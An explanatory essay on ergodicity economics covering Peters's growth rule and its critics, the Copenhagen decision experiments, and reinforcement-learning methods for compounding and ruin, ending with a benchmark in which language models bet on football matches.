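Peters credits the mathematics to Kelly and, before him, to William Whitworth, who analysed repeated gambles in 1870. He describes his own contribution as treating their results as a question of ergodicity. He calls growth maximisation a null model, meaning a simple starting point that leaves out many things people care about. But he also calls the assumption that averages over cases equal averages over time a "pernicious error" at the foundations of economics.

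Peters and Hulme make a stronger claim in the title of a blog post, *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility*. In the long run, a growth maximiser almost surely has more wealth than someone who stakes a different share. More wealth always means more utility, so the growth maximiser almost surely has more utility too, whichever person's utility function is used to measure it.

The gambler from Samuelson's counterexample, whose utility is the square root of her money, would stake exactly half her wealth on this coin every time, and the table gives zero long-run growth for that stake. Peters and Hulme find that she would also get zero long-run growth from an investment whose price fluctuates continuously. In the family of utility functions they consider, anyone less cautious than she is loses wealth exponentially fast.

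Samuelson had already accepted nearly all of this without giving up expected utility. The slogan is convincing only to someone who already doubts that histories that will probably never happen should count for so much.

Peters doubts this because, in his view, an expected value needs a physical justification. He traces the concept to letters that Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged in 1654 about how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game fairly. Their answer was to give each player the expected value of his winnings. Later writers used the same average for a different purpose, to advise gamblers. In the nineteenth century, the physicists Ludwig Boltzmann and James Clerk Maxwell needed averages over time for a gas, but used averages over many imagined copies of it instead. They could defend this because the gas was in equilibrium, so its overall properties stayed the same. That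 defence doesn't usually apply to a person's wealth, which tends to grow or shrink.

Peters also accepts an expected value if real people pool their results, but Peters and Gell-Mann note that with the compounding coin, the size of group needed grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If players pool their wealth only after a hundred rounds, a group of 160,000 contains on average just one of the lucky players who account for half the expected wealth. Pooling after every round takes far fewer people, and Peters's account of insurance builds on this.

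Defenders of expected utility reply that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms already justify averaging utility across possible outcomes. They also offer counterexamples in which following the growth rule leads to absurd choices. The coin toss can't settle the dispute, because both sides agree on all the numbers in it.

Peters also proposes the growth rule as a starting point for legal upper limits on risk, such as banks' capital requirements, a practical conclusion that depends less on the philosophy. He reasons that it is easy to find cases where people should take less risk than the rule allows, for instance because they have already earmarked some of the money, but very hard to find cases where they should take more.

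### A coin that never reaches zero

Peters and Gell-Mann point out that nobody can go bankrupt in this game. Even a hundred tails in a row would leave the player with a positive sum, at least on paper. A player who has lost 99 per cent of her wealth can switch to staking a quarter of what she has each round, and at the long-run growth rate she recovers in about 740 rounds.

If one outcome multiplies wealth by zero, the gambler can go bankrupt. Zero is then an absorbing state, because no later multiplication can raise wealth above it, so anyone following the growth rule declines the gamble whatever the prize. The London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics* lists absorbing states among its current research subjects.

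Kendiukhov (2024), in *Risk Aversion in Non-Ergodic Systems*, simulated a population of 1,000 forecasters who tried to predict the coin's long-run growth by calculating an expected value from their own estimates of the probabilities. In each generation, only the ten with the most accurate predictions survived to produce the next. The forecasters began by giving heads and tails equal chances and ended up treating tails as about 1.6 times as likely as heads. These are roughly the odds at which the expected value of a toss equals its true long-run growth factor of 0.949. When Kendiukhov added a chance of losing everything, the forecasters' bias towards bad outcomes became about ten times as strong.

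Players of the coin game also get plenty of warning, because their losses are evidence about the game. Someone who starts with 100 dollars and stakes everything each time typically has about 12 dollars left after 40 rounds, and she can see that something is wrong and stop. A man who has survived four rounds of Russian roulette has only won prizes, so his record is the same as if the revolver had been empty.

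## The economists' counterexample: ten million dollars with a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin

Anyone who follows the growth rule refuses every gamble that could leave her with nothing. This looks wise in Russian roulette but absurd in a choice described by Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020). *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, their letter to the journal *Nature Physics* with a long supplement, considers someone with 10,000 dollars who must pick one of two processes, each lasting three rounds. The first is certain to shrink her money to half a cent. The second has a 99.9 per cent chance of turning it into ten million dollars and a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving her with nothing.

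Nearly everyone would pick the second. The growth rule compares the expected changes in the logarithm of wealth:

first process: ln(0.005 / 10,000) ≈ −14.5

second process: 0.999 × ln(10,000,000 / 10,000) + 0.001 × ln(0 / 10,000) = 6.9 − ∞ = −∞

The logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so ln 0 counts as minus infinity. Multiplying that by the 0.1 per cent chance of ruin still gives minus infinity, so the half-cent ranks above the gamble under the growth rule.

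This verdict depends on the unlucky outcome being zero or extremely close to it. If bad luck left her with one cent instead of nothing, the second process would rank as highly under the rule as a guaranteed 9.8 million dollars. Without an exact zero, the absurd answer requires an unlucky outcome so small that, written in dollars, it has more than nine thousand zeros after the decimal point. The supplement contains an example of this kind, in which one process divides wealth by a thousand in each round. The other multiplies it by ten, except for one chance in 10,000 of dividing it by a 1 followed by 200,000 zeros. Averaged over the possible outcomes, the first process loses three powers of ten per round and the second loses 19, although the second almost always ends at ten million dollars.

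A supporter of the growth rule might object that it concerns the long run and that three rounds are too few, but letting the player repeat her chosen process for ever does little to justify the rule's choice. The second process would eventually ruin her, as in roulette. Until then it multiplies her money by a thousand each time, and she has a better than even chance of surviving 692 repetitions. The first process leaves her with half a cent after one repetition. The rule ranks the first process higher in the limit only because a vanishingly small fortune is still larger than zero.

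### An infinite penalty for ruin

The growth rule forbids even a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin, however bad the alternative is, as long as the alternative always leaves something. It gave the same result for the gambler who had to stake everything or nothing.

Collins, in *risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, points out that someone with log utility would refuse for the same reason, so the counterexample counts against log utility as well as the growth rule. It doesn't count against expected utility theory as a whole, which allows other utility functions. A gambler whose utility is the square root of her money rates the second process at 0.999 × √10,000,000, or about 3,159, and the first at 0.07.

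Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms rule out infinite penalties. Their continuity axiom requires that someone who prefers a good outcome to a middling one, and the middling one to a terrible one, will give up the middling outcome for a gamble between the other two if the chance of the terrible one is small enough. Someone who rejects this axiom for death should not cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, because crossing carries a small risk of being killed.

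The rule also cannot rank options that all carry some risk of ruin, since a one-in-a-billion chance and a one-in-two chance both score minus infinity. If ruin means death, every choice carries some risk of it, even staying in bed. The half-cent process would lose its advantage if it carried a one-in-a-billion chance of zero, because both processes would then score minus infinity.

One could break such ties by choosing the option with the smaller chance of ruin and comparing growth only when those chances are equal. This rule would distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin from a one-in-two chance, but anyone following it would still turn down the ten million dollars. Setting a limit on losses or on total risk would avoid both problems, but someone would have to choose the limit, and the growth argument provides no basis for choosing it.

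When gains and losses are additive, the growth rule has the opposite fault. Collins simulated 10,000 players who start with 100 dollars and toss the fixed-sum version of Peters's coin 100 times. Their average wealth rose to 609 dollars, and 87 per cent finished ahead, but 5,439 of them fell below zero at some point. The growth rule recommends playing, yet if falling below zero ends the game, more than half the players miss the later gains. Collins concludes that the rule needs an extra assumption to deal with ruin.

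Peters (2020) answered the letter on the journal's next page, in *Reply to: Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. Given the arithmetic, a supporter of the rule can accept the half-cent, deny that anyone's wealth really reaches zero, or add something to the rule. The second option is somewhat plausible for money, since a bankrupt person can usually earn again, but not for death. Peters describes the rule as a null model, which suggests the third option.

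### Whether expected utility assumes ergodicity

Peters criticised expected utility theory for "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". He argued that averaging over possible outcomes treats a person as though she could share her winnings with copies of herself in parallel universes. Doctor and colleagues reply that the theory assumes nothing about time. Under it, a person chooses the probability distribution with the highest average utility, even if she makes the choice only once. Nobody has to receive the average, just as nobody has to roll the 3.5 that a die averages. People also imagine outcomes that may never happen whenever they plan. Doctor and colleagues add that Peters's own theory, unlike expected utility theory, does need an ergodic quantity, because it uses the expected change in transformed wealth to stand for a long-run average.

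The economists are right about this, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to a single choice. Peters can still ask why a person with one life should care about an average over outcomes that mostly won't happen, but then he is disputing the axioms, not exposing a hidden assumption.

In *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, Rao (2021) adds that economists who model growth routinely rescale their equations around a steady growth path, much as Peters transforms wealth. Rao also agrees with Doctor and colleagues, and with the economist Ben Golub, that economists study much besides gambles and have long known of problems with expected utility. Some theories proposed to replace expected utility also reflect Peters's worry about rare disasters. In *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility*, Quiggin (2020) discusses a theory he proposed in 1982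 that can give extra weight to unlikely extreme outcomes. He believes he defended it in the 1980s by arguing that someone who keeps taking small chances of disaster will very probably meet one.

Rao's sharper complaint is that the growth rule treats one gamble and a series of gambles as the same. He compares a single toss of the coin that adds 50 per cent or takes 40 per cent with a commitment to two tosses, and doubts that the rule distinguishes between them. It doesn't, because both shrink wealth by about 5 per cent a round. But the difference could matter to someone who has 100 dollars and needs 200 for an operation. She can't reach 200 dollars with one toss, but two give her a one-in-four chance of 225. Expected utility can take account of that need.

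### Too few predictions, or a wrong one

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, charges the programme with making too few testable predictions to count as science. He starts with an investor who divides her money between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with average return μ and volatility σ. The growth rule tells her to put this share of her wealth into the risky asset:

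θ = (μ − r) / σ²

Expected utility theory, with the power utility functions that economists commonly use, gives

θ = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

where γ measures her aversion to risk and equals 1 for log utility. If the risky asset returns 7 per cent on average with a volatility of 20 per cent, and the safe one returns 2 per cent, the growth rule tells everyone to invest 125 per cent of their wealth, borrowing the extra quarter. An investor with a γ of 2.5 would invest half of hers.

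Toda accepts that observers could test the first formula against what investors do. The growth rule is the easier of the two to refute here, because economists cannot observe γ directly and may fit it to each investor. So "not falsifiable" is too strong. It is also hard to reconcile with the letter by Doctor and colleagues, who object that the rule makes a definite prediction that is wrong.

Toda's other example is a stronger objection to the growth rule. A woman lives through youth, middle age and retirement, earns an income in each period, and must decide how much to spend and how to invest the rest. A doctoral student in economics could solve her problem, but Toda questions how the growth rule would apply to it. Taken literally, the rule would have her spend nothing, because all spending slows the growth of wealth. Doctor and colleagues likewise object that people care about the whole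 pattern of their spending, for instance because they need more money while raising children. By the time Toda revised his paper in 2024, supporters had replied that a mapping exists between the two theories, but he still couldn't see how they would solve the saving problem.

### Growth without psychology

Peters hopes to explain people's decisions mostly by their circumstances, not their tastes. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) argue that this can't work. They describe ergodicity economics as the old advice to maximise growth with "a new metaphysical justification", and hold that any general theory of decisions under uncertainty needs psychology. Kay has put this more mildly, saying that growth-optimal approaches are insufficient on their own. Wanting growth is itself a preference, as Rao's example of poker illustrates.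 Professional gamblers may want their money to grow as fast as possible, but friends at a poker table usually don't, and the rules of poker can't explain the difference.

Eleven supporters of the programme replied in the same journal with *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023). They accuse Ford and Kay of treating the theory as if it applied only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They concede that its results would then be trivial, but maintain that uncertainty is large where the model operates and that the model has predicted behaviour in experiments better than expected utility theory. Ford and Kay responded in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024) that the eleven had misread them and that their own criticism "remains unanswered".

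The reply attributes to Ford and Kay the view that the two theories are equivalent, but their own summary calls growth-optimal approaches "always incompatible" with expected utility theory. The appeal to experiments answers part of Toda's charge, because a theory that predicts laboratory behaviour is testable. It doesn't answer the point about psychology, because if experiments showed that people maximise growth, that would be a finding about their psychology.

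### The Copenhagen experiments

Two experiments in Copenhagen asked whether people take fewer risks when gains and losses compound. Both describe a participant's choices by a single number, η, in the utility function

u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Utility rises in proportion to money at η = 0, behaves like a square root at η = ½, and is logarithmic at η = 1. The growth rule predicts an η of 0 when gains and losses add up and 1 when they compound. Someone who applies one fixed utility function of this form to each choice separately should show the same η in both settings.

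In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) studied 18 people in a brain scanner on two separate days. Participants started each day with 1,000 kroner, about 155 dollars. They first watched a long sequence of abstract images and learned how each one changed their wealth. On one day, every image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner. On the other, every image multiplied their wealth by a fixed factor, ranging from somewhat less than a half to somewhat more than two. Participants then made 312 choices, each between two pairs of images, knowing that each image in the chosen pair had an even chance of taking effect. They didn't see the results, and at the end of the day the experimenters applied ten randomly drawn outcomes to their money.

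The participants' utility functions were close to linear on the additive day and close to logarithmic on the other. The growth rule predicts a rise in η of exactly 1. The preprint, which Collins quotes, gives an average rise of 1.001, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.83 to 1.17.

Critics found several other possible causes. Doctor and colleagues argue that compounding is harder to work out than adding, so participants knew less about their odds on the compounding day, and people tend to avoid bets with unclear odds. The experimenters also replaced any final draw that would have left a participant in debt, which limited the losses from risky bets on the additive day. Collins simulated the payments and found that only 4 per cent would have triggered a new draw, too few in his view to explain the result. He worries more about the learning sessions, in which the experimenters kept wealth between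 0 and 5,000 kroner. This removed the worst histories from the additive day and the best ones from the compounding day.

*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, a later study by Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), tried to remove these problems. The team, which includes Peters, registered its design and analysis before collecting data. It recruited 68 people and analysed data from 58, after excluding two who didn't qualify and eight who hadn't learned the images well enough. Participants completed an additive and a compounding session on the same day, in random order, with 160 choices in each. This time the screen showed their wealth, and a coin toss changed it after every choice. Payment depended on final wealth in the game and averaged about 75 dollars.

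In one choice in the compounding session, the first pair of images multiplied wealth by 2.164 or 0.427, and the second by 1.184 or 0.841. The first pair raised expected wealth by 30 per cent and the second by 1 per cent. But someone who kept choosing the first would lose about 4 per cent a round in the long run, compared with 0.2 per cent for the second. Someone with linear utility would pick the first pair, and someone with log utility would pick the second.

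| | Meder and colleagues | Skjold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 18 | 58 |
| Choices per session | 312 | 160 |
| Results visible during play | No | Yes |
| Estimated η when sums add up | Close to 0 | 0.10 (−0.08 to 0.27) |
| Estimated η when sums compound | Close to 1 | 1.06 (0.66 to 1.46) |

All 58 participants had a higher η in the compounding session. Those who were more cautious in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44, which partly supports the economists' claim that people differ. But the change of setting had a much larger effect than the differences between people.

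In *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*, Collins (2024) calls this "a strong result", with some reservations. The gambles still consisted of images that participants had to remember, and payment depended on how a participant's points compared with other people's, which limited what a very high score could earn. A third experiment gives less clear support for the same conclusion. According to Skjold and colleagues, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, found the shift towards caution only among people who had to answer under time pressure.

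### A fixed utility function that seems to change

Even a clean experiment might not distinguish the growth rule from expected utility theory. Skjold and colleagues tested the growth rule against a version of expected utility theory in which a person judges each gamble on its own, which they acknowledge is a specific interpretation. *Expected Growth Criterion* (2022), which sets out axioms for the growth rule, addresses the critics' demand for a comparison with multi-period expected utility, in which a person looks ahead to later choices. Collins reports Adam Goldstein's argument that, in a simplified model of the first experiment, multi-period expected utility predicts the same shift.

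The reason is that winning can make later bets attractive. Suppose a woman with log utility is offered a coin toss that pays 50 dollars or costs 40. She accepts a single toss only if she has more than 200 dollars. With 190 dollars she refuses, because the toss is worth the same to her as a guaranteed √(240 × 150), or 189.74 dollars. If she may toss twice, and can decide about the second toss after seeing the first, she should toss again if she wins and has 240 dollars, but stop if she loses and has 150. This plan is worth the same to her as a guaranteed 190.07 dollars, which is more than she has now, so she accepts the first toss. An experimenter who saw only that choice would conclude that she was less cautious than log utility allows.

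This doesn't happen when the stakes compound, because with log utility the best choice on each toss doesn't depend on how many follow. So her choices could suggest a lower η in the additive session even though her utility function never changed.

Collins doubts that looking ahead explains the 2021 results, since those participants never saw whether they had won and couldn't adjust their later choices. In the 2026 study, Skjold and colleagues met one objection by showing participants their wealth, but this also let participants adjust their later choices, as the rival explanation requires. They found the same shift in the first and second halves of each session, which is some evidence against that explanation, because looking ahead should matter less as the end approaches. But most of the choices in the second half still had dozens more to follow. We would have to calculate whether looking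 ahead could lower η all the way from about 1 to 0.1 in this design, because the comparison with a fixed η can't show it.

The growth explanation also fails to account for the money participants had outside the laboratory. For someone with savings of 50,000 kroner who could win between nothing and 5,000, the logarithm of total wealth is nearly a straight line over the range of possible outcomes. If she wanted her total wealth to grow as fast as possible, she would be almost indifferent to risk in both sessions. An η of about 1 in the compounding session suggests that participants treated the game as a separate pot of money. Collins calls this narrow bracketing and says that explaining it requires psychology. Expected utility theory has the same difficulty if it assumes that people with savings consider their total wealth.

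### From behaviour to advice

Even if later experiments settled the question in favour of the growth rule, they would show only that people's choices come close to maximising growth in a certain kind of game, not that people ought to choose that way. Rao complains that Peters conflates the two claims. Participants in other experiments reliably underestimate compound growth, but nobody recommends doing so. If common preferences were evidence for a rule, the near-universal preference for the ten million dollars would be evidence against the growth rule.

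The experiments also did not test choices that risked ruin. The worst image in the 2026 study left participants with 43 per cent of their points, and nobody could lose their own money. A person might consistently maximise growth over 160 such choices and still accept a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything.

Evolved behaviour may not be good advice for an individual, even though a way of choosing that left no descendants would have disappeared. Collins tested the connection with a simulated population in which one type of animal always has a single offspring and another has an average of either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances, as in Peters's coin toss. When each animal had its own toss, the gambling type grew by nearly 5 per cent a generation and came to far outnumber the cautious one. Many animals carried the same gene at once, so the gene spread at the ensemble average, which no single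 animal could get. When all the relatives in a family line shared one toss, nearly every line of gamblers dwindled.

He also describes imaginary animals that breed either in a valley or on a plateau and have three offspring each. In three years out of four the sun kills all the young on the plateau, and in the fourth a flood kills all those in the valley. Breeding in the valley gives the highest expected number of surviving offspring, 2.25 per animal, but if every animal does so, the first flood wipes them out. Under the growth rule, a quarter of them breed on the plateau, and the population grows by about 71 per cent a generation in the long run. The infinite penalty is sensible here because the animals can avoid any chance of extinction by dividing themselves between two places, whereas the woman choosing between half a cent and ten million dollars cannot split her choice.

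## A delivery robot trained on expected reward

Engineers who train software by trial and error must first choose which average it will maximise. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more of it. The standard objective is the expected value of the total reward.

Baumann and colleagues begin their tutorial on ergodicity with a delivery robot. It earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point for every time step the trip takes. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1 per cent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps and avoids the crowd. A completed trip therefore earns 90 points on the direct route and 80 on the safe one. If a fatal trip earns nothing, the expected values for a single trip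 are

direct route: 0.99 × 90 = 89.1

safe route: 80

Anyone who compares the routes one trip at a time will choose the direct one on every trip until the robot is gone.

### Counting the trips that never happen

The robot completes its nth trip on the direct route with probability 0.99ⁿ. Its expected total after n trips is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

| Trips planned | Chance of surviving them all on the direct route | Expected total, direct | Total, safe |
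|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89 | 80 |
| 10 | 90% | 852 | 800 |
| 23 | 79% | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 37% | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8,851 | 40,000 |

The safe route has the higher average total if the owner plans 23 or more trips. The direct route's total averages at most 8,910 points, however many trips the owner plans, because the robot completes only 99 deliveries on average before someone destroys it.

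Counting by trips slightly favours the safe route, since a robot on the direct route can make two deliveries in the time the safe route takes for one. At first, the direct route earns 8.9 points per time step and the safe route earns 4. After 1,000 steps the direct route is ahead by 5,649 points to 4,000. The safe route catches up after about 1,900 steps, when both totals are near 7,600 and a robot on the direct route has an 85 per cent chance of having been wrecked. After 10,000 steps the safe route has earned 40,000 points, and the direct route is still below 8,910.

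So maximizing lifetime expected value is enough to keep the robot out of the crowd, without logarithms or time averages. The standard objective in reinforcement learning is a lifetime expected value if it covers the robot's whole working life. The mistake in this example is calculating expected reward for each trip separately.

The direct route adds 9.1 points to the expected value of the next trip, but it carries a 1 per cent chance of losing everything the robot would have earned afterwards. It is a good choice only if those later earnings are worth less than 910 points. An engineer who has to score trips separately could still make the robot avoid the direct route by subtracting more than 910 points whenever the robot is wrecked.

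The deployment threshold depends heavily on how many trips are considered together. Someone considering a single trip will accept the direct route at any hazard below 11 per cent, but someone who must choose one route for 1,000 trips will accept it only if the hazard is below about one in 4,200 per trip.

### Short horizons and heavy discounting

Lifetime expected value protects the robot only if the calculation covers a long enough period. Suppose engineers train it in episodes of 20 deliveries, with one route for the whole episode, and then run it for years. The direct route scores higher in training, by 1,622 points to 1,600, so the robot keeps using that route until someone destroys the robot.

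Sometimes a short horizon is correct. If the owner will scrap the robot after exactly 100 trips, it maximizes its expected total by taking the safe route for the first 89 trips and the direct route for the last 11, when its remaining earnings are too small to be worth protecting. This earns only about 50 points more than taking the safe route on every trip.

Discounting can have the same effect as a short horizon. Most reinforcement learning algorithms multiply each later reward by a further factor γ, a number slightly below one, which keeps endless sums finite. If γ applies once per trip, the discounted totals are

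direct route: 89.1 / (1 − 0.99γ)

safe route: 80 / (1 − γ)

The direct route has the higher discounted score when γ is below about 0.92. If the discount applies to every time step and the points arrive at the end of each trip, that threshold rises to about 0.9992. Engineers often use 0.99 per step, which makes the direct route's discounted score more than twice as high, at 770 points to 359.

A discount can also stand for a real chance that the work will end. If there is an 8 per cent chance after each trip that the delivery company closes, a γ of 0.92 is accurate and the two routes are about equally good. But if an engineer chose γ only because it makes learning faster or more stable, the robot will take risks that its owner would reject. Baumann and colleagues leave open the question of how discounting and ergodicity are connected in reinforcement learning.

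### Why a wreck breaks ergodicity

The strict definition of ergodicity used by Baumann and colleagues requires the two averages to agree at every step. They prove that rewards meet this definition if the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, does not move through the states in a fixed cycle, and starts in a state drawn from the long-run distribution. The proof also assumes that the agent's policy and the environment do not change. A wrecked robot cannot go back to work, so being wrecked is an absorbing state, which violates the first condition. On the direct route, the expected reward for the first trip is 89.1 points, but the average over an endless series of trips is zero. The rewards therefore meet only the looser definition, as in Russian roulette.

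The safe route has the higher time average at any hazard above zero, even if a safe delivery earns only one point. The ranking by lifetime expected value depends on the size of the reward. At one point per delivery, the robot would need 8,910 trips on the safe route to match the most it can earn on average on the direct route.

The time average also cannot rank two dangerous routes, since both score zero, but the expected lifetime total can. If the safe route had a hazard of half a per cent, its expected lifetime total would be 15,920 points, still above the direct route's 8,910.

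Average-reward reinforcement learning, an established alternative to discounting, maximizes the expected reward per step as the number of steps goes to infinity. A robot trained this way would choose the safe route, because the direct route's expected reward per step falls to zero as the chance of survival shrinks. But as Baumann and colleagues point out, it would still stake everything in Peters's coin toss, because a longer horizon does not account for compounding.

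### How a standard algorithm loses the coin toss

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), Baumann, Noorani and colleagues trained an agent on the coin toss using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm. The agent could choose what share of its wealth to stake in each round. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers ran the trained policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds, starting with a wealth of 100 each time. The median final wealth was 0.00025, roughly what a constant stake of 69 per cent would produce.

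The average over the 100 runs was 115. When the researchers ran the same policy a million times, the average rose to about 48,000, because the larger sample included more of the rare jackpots. An algorithm that learns from samples gets a poor estimate of the expected value in such a game, but it can still learn to stake too much.

The simplest remedy is to reward the agent for changes in the logarithm of its wealth. With this reward, the agent trained with PPO reached a median wealth of 5,645. Betting the Kelly stake, a quarter of its wealth, would give a median of about 50,000, so the agent had learned to grow its wealth but had not found the best stake.

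### Learning the right scale from data

The logarithm is the right choice only if gains compound, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment may not know whether they do. Baumann and colleagues therefore estimate a suitable scale from the agent's own history. They record a series of returns, meaning running totals of reward, and fit a curve to show how the size of the next change depends on the current total. If v(u) is the variance of the next change when the total is u, the transformation is

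h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u), with the integral running up to x

This is Peters and Adamou's ergodicity transformation, estimated from data instead of derived from a known equation for wealth. With the transformation learned for the coin game, PPO reached a median of 17,517.

Baumann and colleagues also tried the method on two standard test problems. In cart-pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the episode ends if the pole falls. In reacher, it steers the tip of a jointed arm to a target. After training, the researchers doubled the length of the pole and made one section of the arm half as long again to test whether the policies could cope with unexpected conditions. The transformation improved results slightly in cart-pole. In reacher, the agent trained with it still succeeded with the altered arm, while the ordinary agent ended close to the minimum reward.

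The reacher result is encouraging but weak evidence about ergodicity, because the task involves neither ruin nor obvious compounding. Rescaling the rewards may just have made learning easier. The method also needs a complete series of returns before it can estimate the scale, and it doesn't account for the fact that the right scale may depend on the agent's situation as well as its total reward.

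### Adding growth to the objective

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, change the objective without first looking for a transformation. Their agent maximises

(1 − λ) × expected discounted reward + λ × time-average growth rate

where λ is a number between zero and one that the engineer chooses. The agent estimates the growth rate by adding up its rewards over the last N steps and taking the Nth root, with a minus sign if the sum is negative. This is a modified geometric mean, and it reduces the influence of occasional huge rewards.

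The method improved the median result on a simulated lunar lander for every λ above zero that Sheng and Baumann tried, and on cart-pole for most values. It also raised the average. But the window was only two steps long for the lander and five for cart-pole, neither of which is a long run. The theory also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover a robot that can be destroyed.

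### Training over repeated rounds

A third group changes the training but not the reward. Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, gave agents a choice between a safe action that multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a risky one that either doubles or halves it. The risky action has the higher expected value until the chance of halving reaches 53 per cent, but under the growth rule the safe action is better from 37 per cent. Agents trained on single decisions switched to the safe action near 53 per cent. When each training episode had several rounds, with wealth carried over, the switching point moved towards 37 per cent.

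In another experiment, agents chose what share of their wealth to invest in an asset that either tripled or lost four-fifths of its value. Investing everything maximises expected value whenever the chance of tripling exceeds 29 per cent. At a chance of 50 per cent, the Kelly share is 37.5 per cent. Agents trained on one round at a time invested roughly the share that maximises expected value, while those trained on up to 20 rounds came very close to the Kelly share.

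This is surprising, because the reward in the investment experiment was still the change in wealth over the whole episode. Investing everything gives the highest expected value over 20 rounds, as it does over one. Verbruggen and colleagues explain that an agent mostly experiences typical outcomes. If the asset triples half the time and the agent invests everything for 20 rounds, nearly two-thirds of its expected final wealth comes from episodes with at least 19 wins. Only about one episode in 50,000 has that many wins, and each agent trained for 100,000 episodes.

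The agents learned to maximise growth because they rarely saw the jackpots that dominate the expected value. With enough samples, an agent that maximised this reward perfectly would go back to investing everything. Changing the objective is safer in this respect, because more data then makes the agent better at what its designers want.

Baumann and colleagues acknowledge in the tutorial that researchers have tried these methods only in fairly simple environments. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how far an environment is from being ergodic. All the methods are better suited to compounding than to ruin. After a wreck, for instance, every later change in the robot's total is zero on any scale, so no transformation of the total can make the averages agree.

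### Measuring risk without a final date

Another approach is to keep the rewards as they are and maximise a more cautious measure than their average. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, ask how to do this for an agent that never stops learning. A static risk measure assesses the total reward up to a fixed date, so it leaves out everything that happens later. If the date is extended to infinity, the agent would need unlimited memory. A nested measure works backwards through a chain of future assessments, and the chain is valid only if new information never reverses an earlier ranking of risks. This requirement is too rigid for an agent whose environment keeps changing.

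Rojas and Lee define an ergodic risk measure as one that an agent can calculate accurately from a recent, finite stretch of experience, and that lets the agent revise its assessment of which option is riskier. Their main example uses conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes, say the worst 10 per cent. The agent maximises the long-run average of this quantity for its rewards at each step.

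In one test, the agent chose at every step between two "worlds" with different reward distributions. It settled in one world when Rojas and Lee had it maximise the ordinary average, and moved to the other when they had it focus on the worst outcomes. In a second test, the distributions changed, and the agent kept finding the better world.

This caution might not save the delivery robot. Among the worst 10 per cent of single trips on the direct route, one in ten is a wreck and the rest are successful deliveries, so they average 81 points, still above the safe route's 80. The worst 5 per cent average 72 points, so a measure based only on those trips would rank the safe route higher.

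Rojas and Lee also assume that the agent settles into the same set of states wherever it starts, or that it can reach every state from every other. Without such an assumption, recent experience can badly mislead. A robot that is still working has only successful deliveries on record, so an estimate of the crowd's risk based on that record alone would be zero.

### Asking for help before an irreversible step

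A robot that learns alone can discover that the crowd is dangerous only by being destroyed. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees try every kind of behaviour and assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. They propose an agent that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. Its payoff μₜ in round t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and it maximises the product

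μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. On the direct route every factor is 0.99, and the product falls below one half after 69 trips. A product of this kind directly measures how small risks accumulate, though it gives no credit for the deliveries themselves.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking the mentor for help or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, their algorithm does almost as well as the mentor over a long period, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help shrinks towards zero.

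*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same product as a step towards guarantees for a wider range of environments. It also interprets the objective as limiting total irreversible damage, which makes sense for an agent that can survive some accidents. Under either interpretation, the agent is only about as safe as its mentor, so a robot that learns from someone who walks through the crowd will take the same 1 per cent risk.

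### Language models that bet

Researchers have also begun to test language models in repeated bets that can end in bankruptcy. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had five models bet on football matches from the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models received historical data, built their own forecasts and tried to maximise the long-run growth of their money. Each model's score after a day of matches was the change in the logarithm of its wealth, the quantity that Kelly's rule maximises.

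Every model lost money on average over five runs, from 8 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 90 per cent for Kimi K2.5. Six of the 25 runs ended in bankruptcy. Nearly all the models discussed Kelly's rule, but in nine runs they used no principled method for setting stakes, and in seven they wrote code for the rule but never ran it. Kimi K2.5 accidentally bet 98 per cent of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton.

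According to Grady and colleagues, the models lost money mainly because their forecasts were worse than the market's. The bookmakers' margin of about 5 per cent made losses harder to avoid. Under Kelly's rule, a gambler without an edge should stake nothing. The test required at least one bet on every day of matches, but one GPT-5.4 run came close to staking nothing by switching to penny bets.

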